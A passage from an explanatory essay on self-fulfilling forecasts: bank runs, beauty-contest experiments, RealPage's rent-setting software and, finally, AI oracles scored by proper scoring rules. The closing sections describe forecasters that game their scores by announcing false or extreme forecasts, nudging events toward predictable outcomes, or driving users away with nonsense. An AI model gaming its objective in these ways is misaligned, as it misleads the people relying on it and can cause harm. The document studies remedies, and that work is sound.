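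Players acted more as if they were responding to a partner who weighs both hints equally than as if they were playing the equilibrium. Someone who reasons this way gives the public hint 62.5% of the weight. Cornand and Heinemann showed that if everyone reasoned this way, more precise public information would always raise welfare in Morris and Shin's model. Firms would give the table's announcement with a precision of 1/8 about 19% of the weight, and it would reduce their average squared error to 0.94 instead of raising it to 1.33.

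That reassurance assumes people can judge precision. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, varied the range of error in the public hint. (The term "beauty contest" comes from Keynes, who compared investors to people guessing which faces others will find prettiest.) Players first estimated the hidden number, then chose an action that had to be close to both that number and the actions of the rest of their group, with r = 0.85. The table gives the weight on the public hint.

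| Error range of the public hint | Estimate: theory | Estimate: observed | Action: theory | Action: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice that of the private hint | 10% | 36% | 41% | 61% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 87% | 75% |
| Half that of the private hint | 89% | 74% | 98% | 86% |

People relied too little on good public hints and too much on poor ones, even when they were only estimating the number and had no reason to match anyone. Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that the concern about poor public information is still justified, although for a different reason from Morris and Shin's. It may sometimes be better not to publish inaccurate information at all.

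People may also not read the announcement carefully. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, found that people reacted to public disclosures less than theory predicts, partly because they paid too little attention to them.

### A bank with two true forecasts

Morris and Shin's firms adjust their prices by degrees, and their game has one equilibrium. Bank depositors instead choose between withdrawing and waiting. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows that the depositors' game can have two equilibria even when the bank is sound, one with a run and one without. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example of the model.

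A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar if they run to the end, but only $1 if the bank stops them early. Of the depositors, 25 will need their money early and the other 75 can wait, but nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. The bank therefore offers a kind of insurance. It pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left at the end among those who wait. If a share f withdraws early, each person who waits gets

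2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f) dollars

Each person who waits gets $1.81 if only the 25 withdraw, so the others prefer to wait. That amount falls to $1.28 if 56.25% withdraw, and if more do, waiting pays less than withdrawing.

Suppose an assistant publishes a forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw, and depositors believe it. If the forecast is below 56.25%, only the 25 who need cash withdraw, but if it is above that, everyone does. In the drawing, the circles show the outcome of each forecast, the dots mark where the outcome equals the forecast, and an X marks each forecast that comes true.

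```
share who withdraw
100% |                o  o  o  X
     |                      .
 75% |                   .
     |                .
 50% |             .
     |          .
 25% | o  o  X  o  o
     |    .
  0% | .
     +---------------------------
       0%          50%         100%
              share forecast
```

Forecasts of 25% and 100% are both self-fulfilling. No depositor can gain by ignoring either one, because a person who waits while everyone else withdraws gets nothing. Depositors receive an average of $1.68 without a run and $1 in a run, when the bank can pay only 78 of them before it runs out of money. Diamond and Dybvig note that a run leaves everyone worse off than if they had invested without a bank.

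Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the good forecast from the disastrous one. It can even favour a disastrous forecast over a harmless one, since a forecast of 40% is false but doesn't cause a run. An assistant that mistakenly forecasts 60% does cause a run, and if it then corrects its forecast to match what happened, it will announce 100% and be right. Copying the last outcome made the forecast swing back and forth in the cafeteria, but here it would keep the forecast at 100%.

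Diamond points out that depositors who expect no run will start one only if their beliefs change a lot. The trigger has to be something that nearly all of them see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about the bank could be enough even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect others to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and a negative government forecast among the possible triggers. Diamond adds that it makes sense for a bank to have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street and conclude that a run has begun.

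Changing the game can remove the danger of a run, but improving the forecaster would not. If the bank promises to stop paying after the first 25 withdrawals, those who wait will get $1.81 whatever the others try to do, so a forecast that everyone will withdraw no longer comes true. Deposit insurance works in a similar way, and if people trust it, the government never has to pay. When the number of people who need cash varies, stopping withdrawals may leave some of them unable to get it. Diamond and Dybvig showed that insurance can avoid this problem, because the government can tax people after seeing how many have withdrawn.

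### How small private differences can leave one equilibrium

The two equilibria exist partly because all depositors have exactly the same information about the bank. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games without this assumption, which they called global games. Suppose a bank has strength θ, and waiting is worth θ − f more than withdrawing, where f is the share of depositors who withdraw. If everyone knows that θ is between 0 and 1, both a run and no run are equilibria. If everyone knows that θ is below 0, they all withdraw whatever they expect others to do, and if they know it is above 1, they all wait.

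Now suppose each depositor sees θ with a small private error and has no other information. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 withdraws. A depositor whose estimate is exactly 0 expects half the others to have lower estimates and therefore withdraw, which makes waiting worth about −½, so this depositor withdraws too. Anyone with a slightly higher estimate also expects enough withdrawals to make waiting a loss, and the same reasoning continues up to an estimate of ½. It also works downwards from 1, since a depositor with an estimate of 1 expects at least half the others to wait. The two chains of reasoning meet at ½, so in the only equilibrium depositors withdraw if their estimates are below ½ and wait if they are above it.

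This equilibrium can still turn out badly. A bank with strength 0.4 would survive if its depositors stayed calm, but nearly all of them withdraw.

A public report on the bank's strength can bring back the second equilibrium. Depositors who all rely on the same report have similar estimates and know it, so someone with a low private figure no longer expects half the others to be more pessimistic. Morris and Shin note that there is a single equilibrium only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. In this example, with normally distributed errors and a typical error of 0.1 in the public report, private errors must be below about 0.034 for there to be one equilibrium whatever the report contains. Halving the report's error to 0.05 lowers that limit to about 0.009.

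If private and public errors are both 0.1, a reported figure above about 0.75 rules out a run on a bank of middling strength, and one below about 0.25 makes a run unavoidable. Between those values, depositors could all stay or all leave after reading the same accurate report. Market prices can have a similar effect, because everyone can see them and they reflect what many traders know.

Cornand and Heinemann describe an earlier laboratory experiment that compared perfect public information with noisy private signals in games of this kind. Public information made outcomes slightly more efficient, although in theory it also allowed the worse equilibrium.

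## Rent-setting software: advice that serves its users and harms others

Advice to competing sellers can make everyone who follows it better off at their customers' expense, whereas a bank run harms the depositors who act on the forecast. A landlord can usually gain by charging slightly less than the others in town and filling more flats, but an adviser who serves many landlords could help them all avoid undercutting one another. Economists call this hub-and-spoke collusion, because the firms coordinate through a central company rather than directly.

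The US government made this accusation against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software. RealPage denies the accusation and settled the federal case without a trial.

### How the software arrived at a rent

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, RealPage collected data from the programs landlords use to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy. Competitors could not normally see most of this data.

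One product, AI Revenue Management, fed the data into three forecasting models. One predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a given building, and the other two predicted how likely current tenants were to renew. The software used these forecasts to estimate supply and demand in the building, compared the estimates with the landlord's target number of leases, and recommended a rent each day. The landlord could accept the recommendation or set a different rent.

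Rules that RealPage called guardrails could override the models. According to the government's complaint, the software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,600, and the models alone would recommend $1,300 in a weak season and $1,700 in a strong one. The floor raises the weak-season recommendation to $1,400, while the strong-season recommendation stays at $1,700. The average recommendation rises from $1,500 to $1,550, although the demand forecasts are the same.

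### The accusation and the defence

The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and its customers had illegally agreed to share confidential data, and to align their prices by using the software as designed. Landlords could do both without speaking to one another, although the government alleged that some also discussed pricing at meetings RealPage hosted.

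The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a later settlement with one of the landlords, Pinnacle, explains why confidential data matter. Renters often visit several buildings and compare prices. Landlords who can't see one another's private data are more likely to act independently and compete harder for these renters. For example, a landlord who doesn't know the discount at the building across the street may have to offer a generous one to be safe.

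RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argued that the private data had lowered rents because they included rents typically below the advertised ones (The MortgagePoint, *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm*, 2025). This is plausible. A flat advertised at $1,600 with one month free costs the tenant about $1,467 a month over a year, so software that used only the advertised rent would overestimate the competitor's price. But a rival landlord would also learn from the private data that there is little need to charge much less than $1,467.

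### The temptation to refuse

Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested whether advice can weaken competition between people who are free to ignore it. In their game, three firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm that produces q earns

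profit = q × (99 − total output)

For a landlord, producing less would mean leaving flats empty to keep rents high. If a firm's two rivals together produce K, its best response is

q = (99 − K) / 2

In equilibrium all three firms produce the same amount, so K is 2q and each produces 24.75. Their joint profit is highest if each produces only 16.5. The table shows what happens if they all produce 16.5, and if one firm then deviates.

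| | Firm's output | Each rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 24.75 | 24.75 | 25.75 | 612.56 | 612.56 |
| All three hold back | 16.50 | 16.50 | 50.50 | 816.75 | 816.75 |
| One firm deviates | 33.00 | 16.50 | 34.00 | 1,089.00 | 544.50 |

Advice to produce 16.5 therefore fails the obedience constraint. A firm that expects the others to follow the advice can earn a third more by ignoring it.

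Buyers lose more than the firms gain. When all three firms hold back, their combined profit rises by about 613. If the price formula reflects what buyers are willing to pay, buyers lose about 1,531, because some pay nearly twice as much and others stop buying.

### An experiment with 43 small markets

Rebholz and colleagues had 129 people play this game in 43 groups of three for 25 rounds. Everyone saw the whole group's output after each round. Eleven groups received no advice. For the others, an algorithm calculated each player's best response to what the other two had just produced and added a small random error. Some of these groups received the figures as individual recommendations, and others received one shared recommendation based on the figures' average.

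In another set of groups, the algorithm subtracted 8.25 (the difference between 24.75 and 16.5) from each individual recommendation. Players knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but nobody told them about the bias. The table gives approximate final-round results, calculated from the trends that Rebholz and colleagues fitted to the data.

| Advice | Output per player | Profit per player |
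|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 435 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.4 | 448 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual, biased downwards | 21.5 | 700 |

Players with biased advice produced 6.13 fewer units than players with no advice and 3.40 fewer than players with unbiased individual advice. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only narrowly (p = 0.042). Players with biased advice also earned significantly more than players with no advice or shared advice. They earned about 109 more than players with unbiased individual advice, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.086).

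The comparison with unbiased individual advice is the most informative, because only the bias differed. Players without advice came to produce more than the equilibrium output and lost much of their profit to competition, so even honest advice would have helped them. The case for collusion therefore depends mainly on the difference of 3.40 units, which comes from only about twenty groups. If that estimate is right, biased advice would have a large effect on buyers, cutting total output by about ten units and raising the price from about 25 to 35.

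The biased advice could not have kept players at 16.5. If all three had produced that amount, each player's best response would have been 33, and the algorithm would have recommended 24.75. Apart from the random error, the advice matches what players are already doing only if

q = (99 − 2q)/2 − 8.25

which gives q = 20.625. The final output of about 21.5 was close to this, but not because players obeyed precisely. Throughout the game, their output differed from the advice by about 6.5 units on average.

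If the players had followed the advice exactly, their output would have swung back and forth, as the cafeteria queue does when everyone copies yesterday's. If all three had produced 30, the biased advice would have been 11.25 each, and once they followed that, 30 again. People who move only part of the way towards the advice dampen these swings. An adviser can therefore shift a whole market even if people don't follow its advice closely, so landlords' ability to decline RealPage's recommendations doesn't show that the recommendations had little effect.

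### Why users might follow the advice anyway

A firm that deviates when everyone is producing 16.5 gains about 272 in that round. If its rivals respond by going back to the equilibrium permanently, it then loses about 204 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. Holding back is worthwhile if

816.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,089 + 612.56 × δ / (1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least 4/7, or about 57%. With ten firms instead of three, it would have to be at least 75%. Landlords can change their rents daily, so they have little reason to discount the next round heavily. The threat works only if rivals notice a rent cut, and software that pools everyone's data could reveal one quickly.

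Repetition alone doesn't explain the experiment's results, because the players knew that round 25 was the last. In theory, nothing deters them from deviating in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in round 24, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A modest bias is easier to sustain than full collusion because a firm gains less by ignoring the advice. In this game, the profit that a firm gives up is the square of the distance between its output and its best response. If every firm follows the biased advice and produces 20.625, each earns about 766, but any one of them could earn about 834 by ignoring it. The gain is about 68, compared with 272 under full collusion, when every firm produces 16.5.

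A shared recommendation can also give firms that want to fix prices a price to settle on without any discussion. Rebholz and colleagues cite an experiment by Hunold and Werner in which shared advice made it easier for sellers to collude on prices. The biased advice in Rebholz and colleagues' own study was private, so it could not serve this purpose, and they did not test a shared version. They also can't rule out that the recommended number worked as an anchor, pulling people's choices towards it even if it contained no useful information about their rivals.

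Software can also make recommendations inconvenient to refuse. A manager who receives new recommendations every day for hundreds of flats may not check each one. RealPage offered an auto-accept feature that applied recommended rents automatically. In an antitrust lawsuit, states allege that the company used several strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026).

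### Satisfied users and absent customers

After the game, Rebholz and colleagues asked players whether they trusted the algorithm, whether it was well equipped for the game and whether it would act to their advantage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 3.23 with biased advice and 3.29 with unbiased individual advice, a difference well within chance. Players had no obvious reason to trust the biased algorithm less, since they earned at least as much with it. The study has no ratings from buyers because they were represented only by a formula for the price.

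Landlords' satisfaction likewise can't show that the software's influence is benign, because they would renew their subscriptions and recommend it to others whether it forecast demand well or helped them collude. Tenants harmed by the software can't switch to another product, as drivers can when an app gives them bad advice, because tenants aren't the subscribers.

Some of those tenants may live in buildings that don't use the software. Suppose each landlord's best response is to charge $750 plus half the average rent in town, so that everyone charges $1,500 in equilibrium. Software then leads half the landlords to charge $100 more than their best response. Rent rises by $150 to $1,650 in buildings that use the software, and by $50 to $1,550 in the others, for an average of $1,600. A researcher who compared the two kinds of building would find a difference of $100, and so underestimate the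 increase in buildings that use the software by a third.

### What happened to rents

One reading of the evidence is that the software only made rents respond better to demand. Suppose a building with 100 flats can fill them all at $1,600 in a strong year and at $1,400 in a weak one, and each $10 above those rents leaves one flat empty. A manager who charges $1,500 every year has ten empty flats in weak years. Good software would recommend $1,600 in strong years and $1,400 in weak ones. The average recommended rent would still be $1,500, but the landlord would earn more and the ten flats would have tenants in weak years.

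Collusive software would also raise rents in strong years, so evidence from a boom can't show whether the software is collusive. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation drew attention to the software, reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting it and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. But this account doesn't show what the landlord would have charged without the software. A better test is whether rents fall in weak years as readily as they rise in strong ones, and whether a landlord's rents rise as more of its competitors adopt the software.

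The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found support for both explanations. Buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others in booms and lowered them more in busts, which fits the demand explanation. But Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination, and estimated in 2024 that it added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed independently, which nobody can observe directly.

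A newer range comes from a settlement between renters and 41 landlords and property managers. According to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a $1,500 rent, that would be roughly $30 to $195 a month. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement without ruling on whether they had overcharged anyone.

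The evidence makes some harm to renters likely, but the amount is uncertain. The software can both improve forecasts and coordinate rents. Better forecasting alone is hard to reconcile with the alleged price floor, because following demand would not require stricter limits on rent decreases than on increases.

### The settlement and what followed

RealPage and the Justice Department announced their settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The main terms cover the software's data and design.

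| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Daily recommendations | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Geography | No variable narrower than a state in the three current models, or than the whole country in future ones |
| Price limits | The same percentage below the floor as above the ceiling, set by each landlord |
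| Target number of leases | No artificial reductions |
| Accepting recommendations | No requirement or incentive to accept, and each landlord sets any auto-accept feature individually |
| Meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies, or of market trends based on private data |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

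The one-year limit matches the most common length of a US lease, so most rents in the older data will no longer be current. The geographic limit is meant to keep the models from learning about local markets, which are usually smaller than a state. In the earlier example, where the software recommended $1,700 against a ceiling of $1,600, it would now have to let rents fall to about $1,312 instead of stopping at $1,400.

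Restricting only the software's data would not prevent all of the harm. In the experiment, output fell even though the biased algorithm used only figures that every player could already see. The rules on price limits, lease targets and acceptance are therefore also important. But competing landlords can still use the same model, and may receive similar recommendations from it even without current private data.

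A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), but nine states continued their own claims against RealPage. The Illinois Attorney General announced on October 2 that a court had refused to dismiss those claims. Of the six property managers in the federal case, only Camden Property Trust had not agreed to settle by September, according to Multifamily Dive. The renters' settlement, worth $359.9 million before legal fees and other costs, received final approval on October 15, but their claims against RealPage itself continue.

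The governors of California and New York also signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia, Seattle, San Francisco and Minneapolis have passed their own restrictions. RealPage challenged New York's law, and a federal court temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing part of it. Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* that the company was urging the court in late October 2026 to stand by that decision.

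## An AI forecaster rewarded for being right

Landlords who use rent-setting software profit when rents rise, so they might want its advice to push rents up. But a forecaster could steer people even if its developers wanted only accurate answers. This matters for a proposal in AI safety called an oracle, an AI system that answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own in the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that an oracle might be safer than a system that acts by itself and still have many uses. But people act on an oracle's answers, and Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke discussed in 2017 how those answers could influence the events they describe.

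Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents the problem through a story about a prediction machine. An engineer suggests that the machine may not distinguish its answer from the event it predicts, so any answer would look certain once the machine took it as given. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that this need not happen by default. The machine's model of the world might include a device that makes good predictions without identifying that device as the machine itself, much as people have to study brains to learn how their own work.

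However, a system can arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself. If its operators keep asking the same question and add each answer to its data, the system may keep changing its answer until it reaches one that comes true. The training process matters more than self-knowledge. If developers adjust the system after people have read and reacted to its forecasts, they reinforce whatever earned good scores, which may include making people more predictable. Training creates no such pressure if the system learns only from old records that its forecasts could not have affected.

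### How to reward an honest forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Let p be the published probability of an event, q the true probability, and S(p, q) the score the forecaster can expect. The rule is proper if honesty does at least as well as anything else:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q

It is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast does worse. One strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train language models to predict text with the same formula. Another is squared error, where a lower number is better. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

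q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event itself. A weather forecaster can't change q, so they can reduce only the error, which is zero when p = q. If people react to the forecast, q depends on p, and the forecaster can also lower the loss by making the event more predictable.

### Why certainty pays

Suppose drivers fill their tanks early when they expect a petrol shortage, so that the chance of a shortage would be 50% if the forecaster announced 50%, and 90% if it announced 90%. Either forecast would be honest, because the announced probability would match the actual one. The expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the 90% forecast. A forecaster that minimises expected squared error therefore announces 90%, which makes a shortage nearly twice as likely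 as it would be if the forecaster announced 50%.

The forecaster would make the same choice if the event were a hospital meeting its targets, because the score doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the event to happen. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when any of several forecasts of a yes-or-no event would come true if announced, a strictly proper scoring rule always gives the best score to the highest or the lowest. In their example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, and 10% and 90% score equally well under squared error.

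The best-scoring forecast may also be false. Suppose that in another town the true chance of a shortage is

q = 0.24 + 0.4p

Here only a forecast of 40% comes true. The table shows how other forecasts score.

| Forecast | True chance | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
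| 30% | 36% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |

A forecast of 20% scores best, although the true chance of a shortage is then 32%, because the event becomes predictable enough to outweigh the error. Forecasting that a shortage is impossible scores as well as telling the truth. The 20% forecast happens to make shortages rarer, but if the event were a charity reaching its fundraising target, the best-scoring forecast would make success less likely.

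### How far the forecast can be off

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem for every reaction function. Their argument starts with a world in which the true chance always equals the forecast. There, a strictly proper rule must give some other forecast a better score than, for example, a forecast of 50%. If people's reactions pull the true chance very slightly towards 50%, only that forecast is honest, but the other one still scores better. For example, if q = 0.025 + 0.95p, a forecast of 100% leads to a true chance of 97.5% and an expected squared error of 0.025, while the honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25.

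With squared error, there is a simple formula for the gap. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, then

p − q = slope × (p − ½)

where the slope is how much q rises for each unit of p. In the second town this gives 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.12, the 12 points in the table. Honesty is therefore best only in special cases, such as when the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest answer is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version: if nature draws the reaction function at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule some outcome out.

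The gap can be as large as half the slope, but no larger. If q = 0.2 + 0.4p, the honest forecast is 33% and the best-scoring one is 0%, although the event then happens 20% of the time. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty more heavily and limits the gap to about 0.22 times the slope. In the second town, the best-scoring forecast under this rule is about 27%, when the true chance is about 35%.

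To see how common such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. For 948 of them, they found the forecast that scored best under squared error. The average distance between that forecast and the true odds was 0.10. Nobody knows whether real reactions resemble these random ones, so the figure is only a rough guide.

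For a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the error as small as desired, provided we know the largest possible slope. However, these rules penalize mistakes very unevenly. To keep the error in the second town within one percentage point, a rule of their exponential type would penalize a small mistake near 67% almost 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same kind of unevenness. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

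### Seeking influence and drifting into it

These results describe a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. In ordinary retraining, developers instead treat the latest outcomes as given and fit the forecast to them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this as a cycle in which people's reactions to each new model change the data used to fit the next one.

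In the second town, a forecast of 20% produces shortages 32% of the time. The retrained forecaster announces 32%, which raises the true chance to 36.8%. With further retraining, the forecasts rise to 36.8%, 38.7% and 39.5%, approaching 40%, which would come true if announced. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such repeated retraining leads to self-fulfilling forecasts if people's reactions aren't too strong. When several forecasts would come true, the one that retraining reaches depends on accidents such as the starting forecast.

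Drifting is safer because nothing in the process pushes towards the more predictable outcome, but it can still lead to a bad one. The assistant that Góis and colleagues trained for accuracy drifted to an equilibrium in which nobody helped to prevent a disaster. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, because the data that people produce in response to the model never contradict it.

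Hudson (2025) gives an example in *Joint Scoring Rules* in which drifting and seeking influence lead to very different results. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast can be right. Retraining would make the forecast alternate. A forecast of 90% brings extra care and 20% of patients die, so the next forecast is 20%, extra care stops and 90% die. A forecaster that minimises squared error would instead announce exactly 70%. These patients then get no extra care and 90% die, but the expected loss is 0.13, whereas any forecast above 70% would have an expected loss of more than 0.41.

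Hudson describes several ways such a forecaster could arise even if developers never intend to build one. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data and then apply what it learned where it can influence events. Competition could also favor forecasters that influence events, if customers move to whichever company has the best record.

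That selection would be stronger in some cases than in others. In the second town, the false forecast of 20% beats the honest one by only 0.008 per question, and customers would need about 5,500 independent questions to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. Between self-fulfilling forecasts of 50% and 90%, the difference is 0.16, and about nine questions would be enough. The company that announced 90% would also have told the truth every time, so I think a hidden preference among true forecasts is a more realistic worry than false forecasts.

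### A loss that expresses no preference

The cafeteria assistant's loss compares the published odds with the true odds, so it is zero at both 50% and 90% and gives the assistant no reason to prefer one over the other. In the second town, the loss is zero at 40% and positive at 20%. Geiger and colleagues avoided plain squared error because a forecast that doesn't come true can have a smaller squared error than one that does, so the most accurate forecast by that measure might not be an equilibrium.

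The choice also bears on their warning that an assistant might publish poor forecasts to drive users away. Suppose the noon queue is 40 or 60 long, with equal odds, when people use the app, and always 70 when they don't. With users, the best single-number forecast is 50, which has a squared error of 100. Without them, a forecast of 70 has no error. An assistant that minimised its squared error over many months could therefore gain by publishing nonsense until everyone deleted the app. Under Geiger and colleagues' loss, announcing equal odds of 40 and 60 already scores a perfect zero, so driving people away can't improve the score.

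Nobody observes the true odds. When queues of 40 and 60 are equally likely, a single day shows only one of them. In the cafeteria trial, Geiger and colleagues therefore had to use squared error instead to compare their methods. They conjectured that under suitable conditions it leads to the same best forecasts in the long run.

### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rorke's work led to proposals that remove the influence by asking the forecaster what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Operators can score such forecasts by hiding some answers at random and grading only those. The forecaster then can't improve its score by influencing readers, because the answers people read aren't graded.

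For the hospital, it is useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The answer is 90%, which is the patient's risk if the doctors don't step in. This kind of forecast is often unsuitable for a crowd. Drivers want to know how full a road will be after everyone has read the forecast. If the forecast assumed that nobody would read it, they would all take the road that would otherwise have been empty.

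Hiding answers also has direct drawbacks. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they have to ask a hundred questions for each one they can grade, and sooner or later they will hide a warning that someone needed. They must also keep hidden answers from reaching anyone, including other forecasters whose predictions people read.

### Conditional forecasts

An alternative is to ask for one forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of an epidemic. If the forecast is many infections, the government imposes social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is few infections, the government does nothing and many infections follow. Either forecast turns out wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right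 whatever the government decides.

Conditioning a forecast on the response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which factors influence which others, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Conditional forecasts suit a government or a doctor choosing between a few actions better than they suit a cafeteria, where the response consists of everyone's choices of when to eat. A forecast of the form "if half of you come at noon, the queue will be 20 long" may be correct, but it leaves out what the diners most want to know, which is how many people will come at noon.

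Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a false answer about an action that nobody takes. In the hospital, an honest forecaster announces a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The doctors give the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster claims that the risk with care is 95%, the doctors withhold the care. The 90% forecast is then correct, and the expected squared error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false claim about care is never tested, and 90% of the patients die instead of 20%.

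One known remedy is for the doctors to sometimes pick an action at random and give more weight to the scores from actions they rarely choose. Any claim might then be tested. But some patients would have to go without care that the doctors believe would save them, and Hudson notes that people often can't commit to this.

Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One applies when the decision maker can state a goal. The forecaster's score then depends mainly on that goal, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the hospital, the forecaster could earn a point for each patient who survives. Honest forecasts then earn the best score, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse action attractive. But someone has to write down what they value, which is harder for a city than for a ward. This method also gives the oracle a stake in what happens, which oracles were meant not to have.

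The other solution brings back the idea behind the cafeteria loss, with a way to estimate it. If n similar cases receive the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, the estimated error is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

If ten separate towns react to forecasts as the second town does, the estimated error averages 0.0144 for a forecast of 20% and zero for a forecast of 40%. The estimate from a single set of ten towns can be very different, even negative, but a forecaster that optimizes its average score does best by being honest. For conditional forecasts, this scoring method rewards honesty about the actions people take, but not about those they never take.

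The method needs at least two comparable cases, which a presidential election doesn't provide. It also doesn't determine which true forecast the forecaster publishes when there are several.

### Rival forecasters

Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the results always sum to zero. A forecaster that makes the event more predictable raises everyone's score by the same amount and gains nothing. It can gain only by predicting more accurately than the others.

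In the hospital example, suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, when it is actually 20%. The doctors withhold the care, both forecasters are right about the 90% risk without it, and each gets a net score of zero. If one forecaster instead announced the true 20%, the doctors would give the care, because they judge each action by the most favourable forecast for it. That forecaster would have an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with about 0.72 for its rival. Since either forecaster can improve its score by announcing the true risk, the shared false claim is not an equilibrium.

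Hudson proved that with at least two forecasters who know the true odds, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proved that, among rules that don't build in a preference for particular outcomes, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Honest incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The method is practical even with many options, because the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half contains the better choice, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand options.

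The same idea works for a single public forecast. Suppose the second town reacts to the average of two forecasts, and both are 20%. A forecaster that switches to 40% raises the true chance to 36%. It is then 4 points off while its rival is 16 points off, so it wins by moving closer to the truth. But if forecasts of 50% and 90% would each be accurate once published, rivals who agree on either one may have no reason to change. Competition removes the reward for choosing 90%, but it doesn't ensure that they settle on the better forecast.

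The main weakness is the assumption that all the forecasters know the truth. Two copies of one model may share a mistake. If both wrongly believe that extra care is useless, neither will challenge the other, and the hospital will never find out. Different models with different data would be less likely to agree on an error, but the theorem would not strictly apply to them. Hudson lists a version of the theorem for forecasters with unequal information as future work.

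### Measuring how far a forecaster can move people

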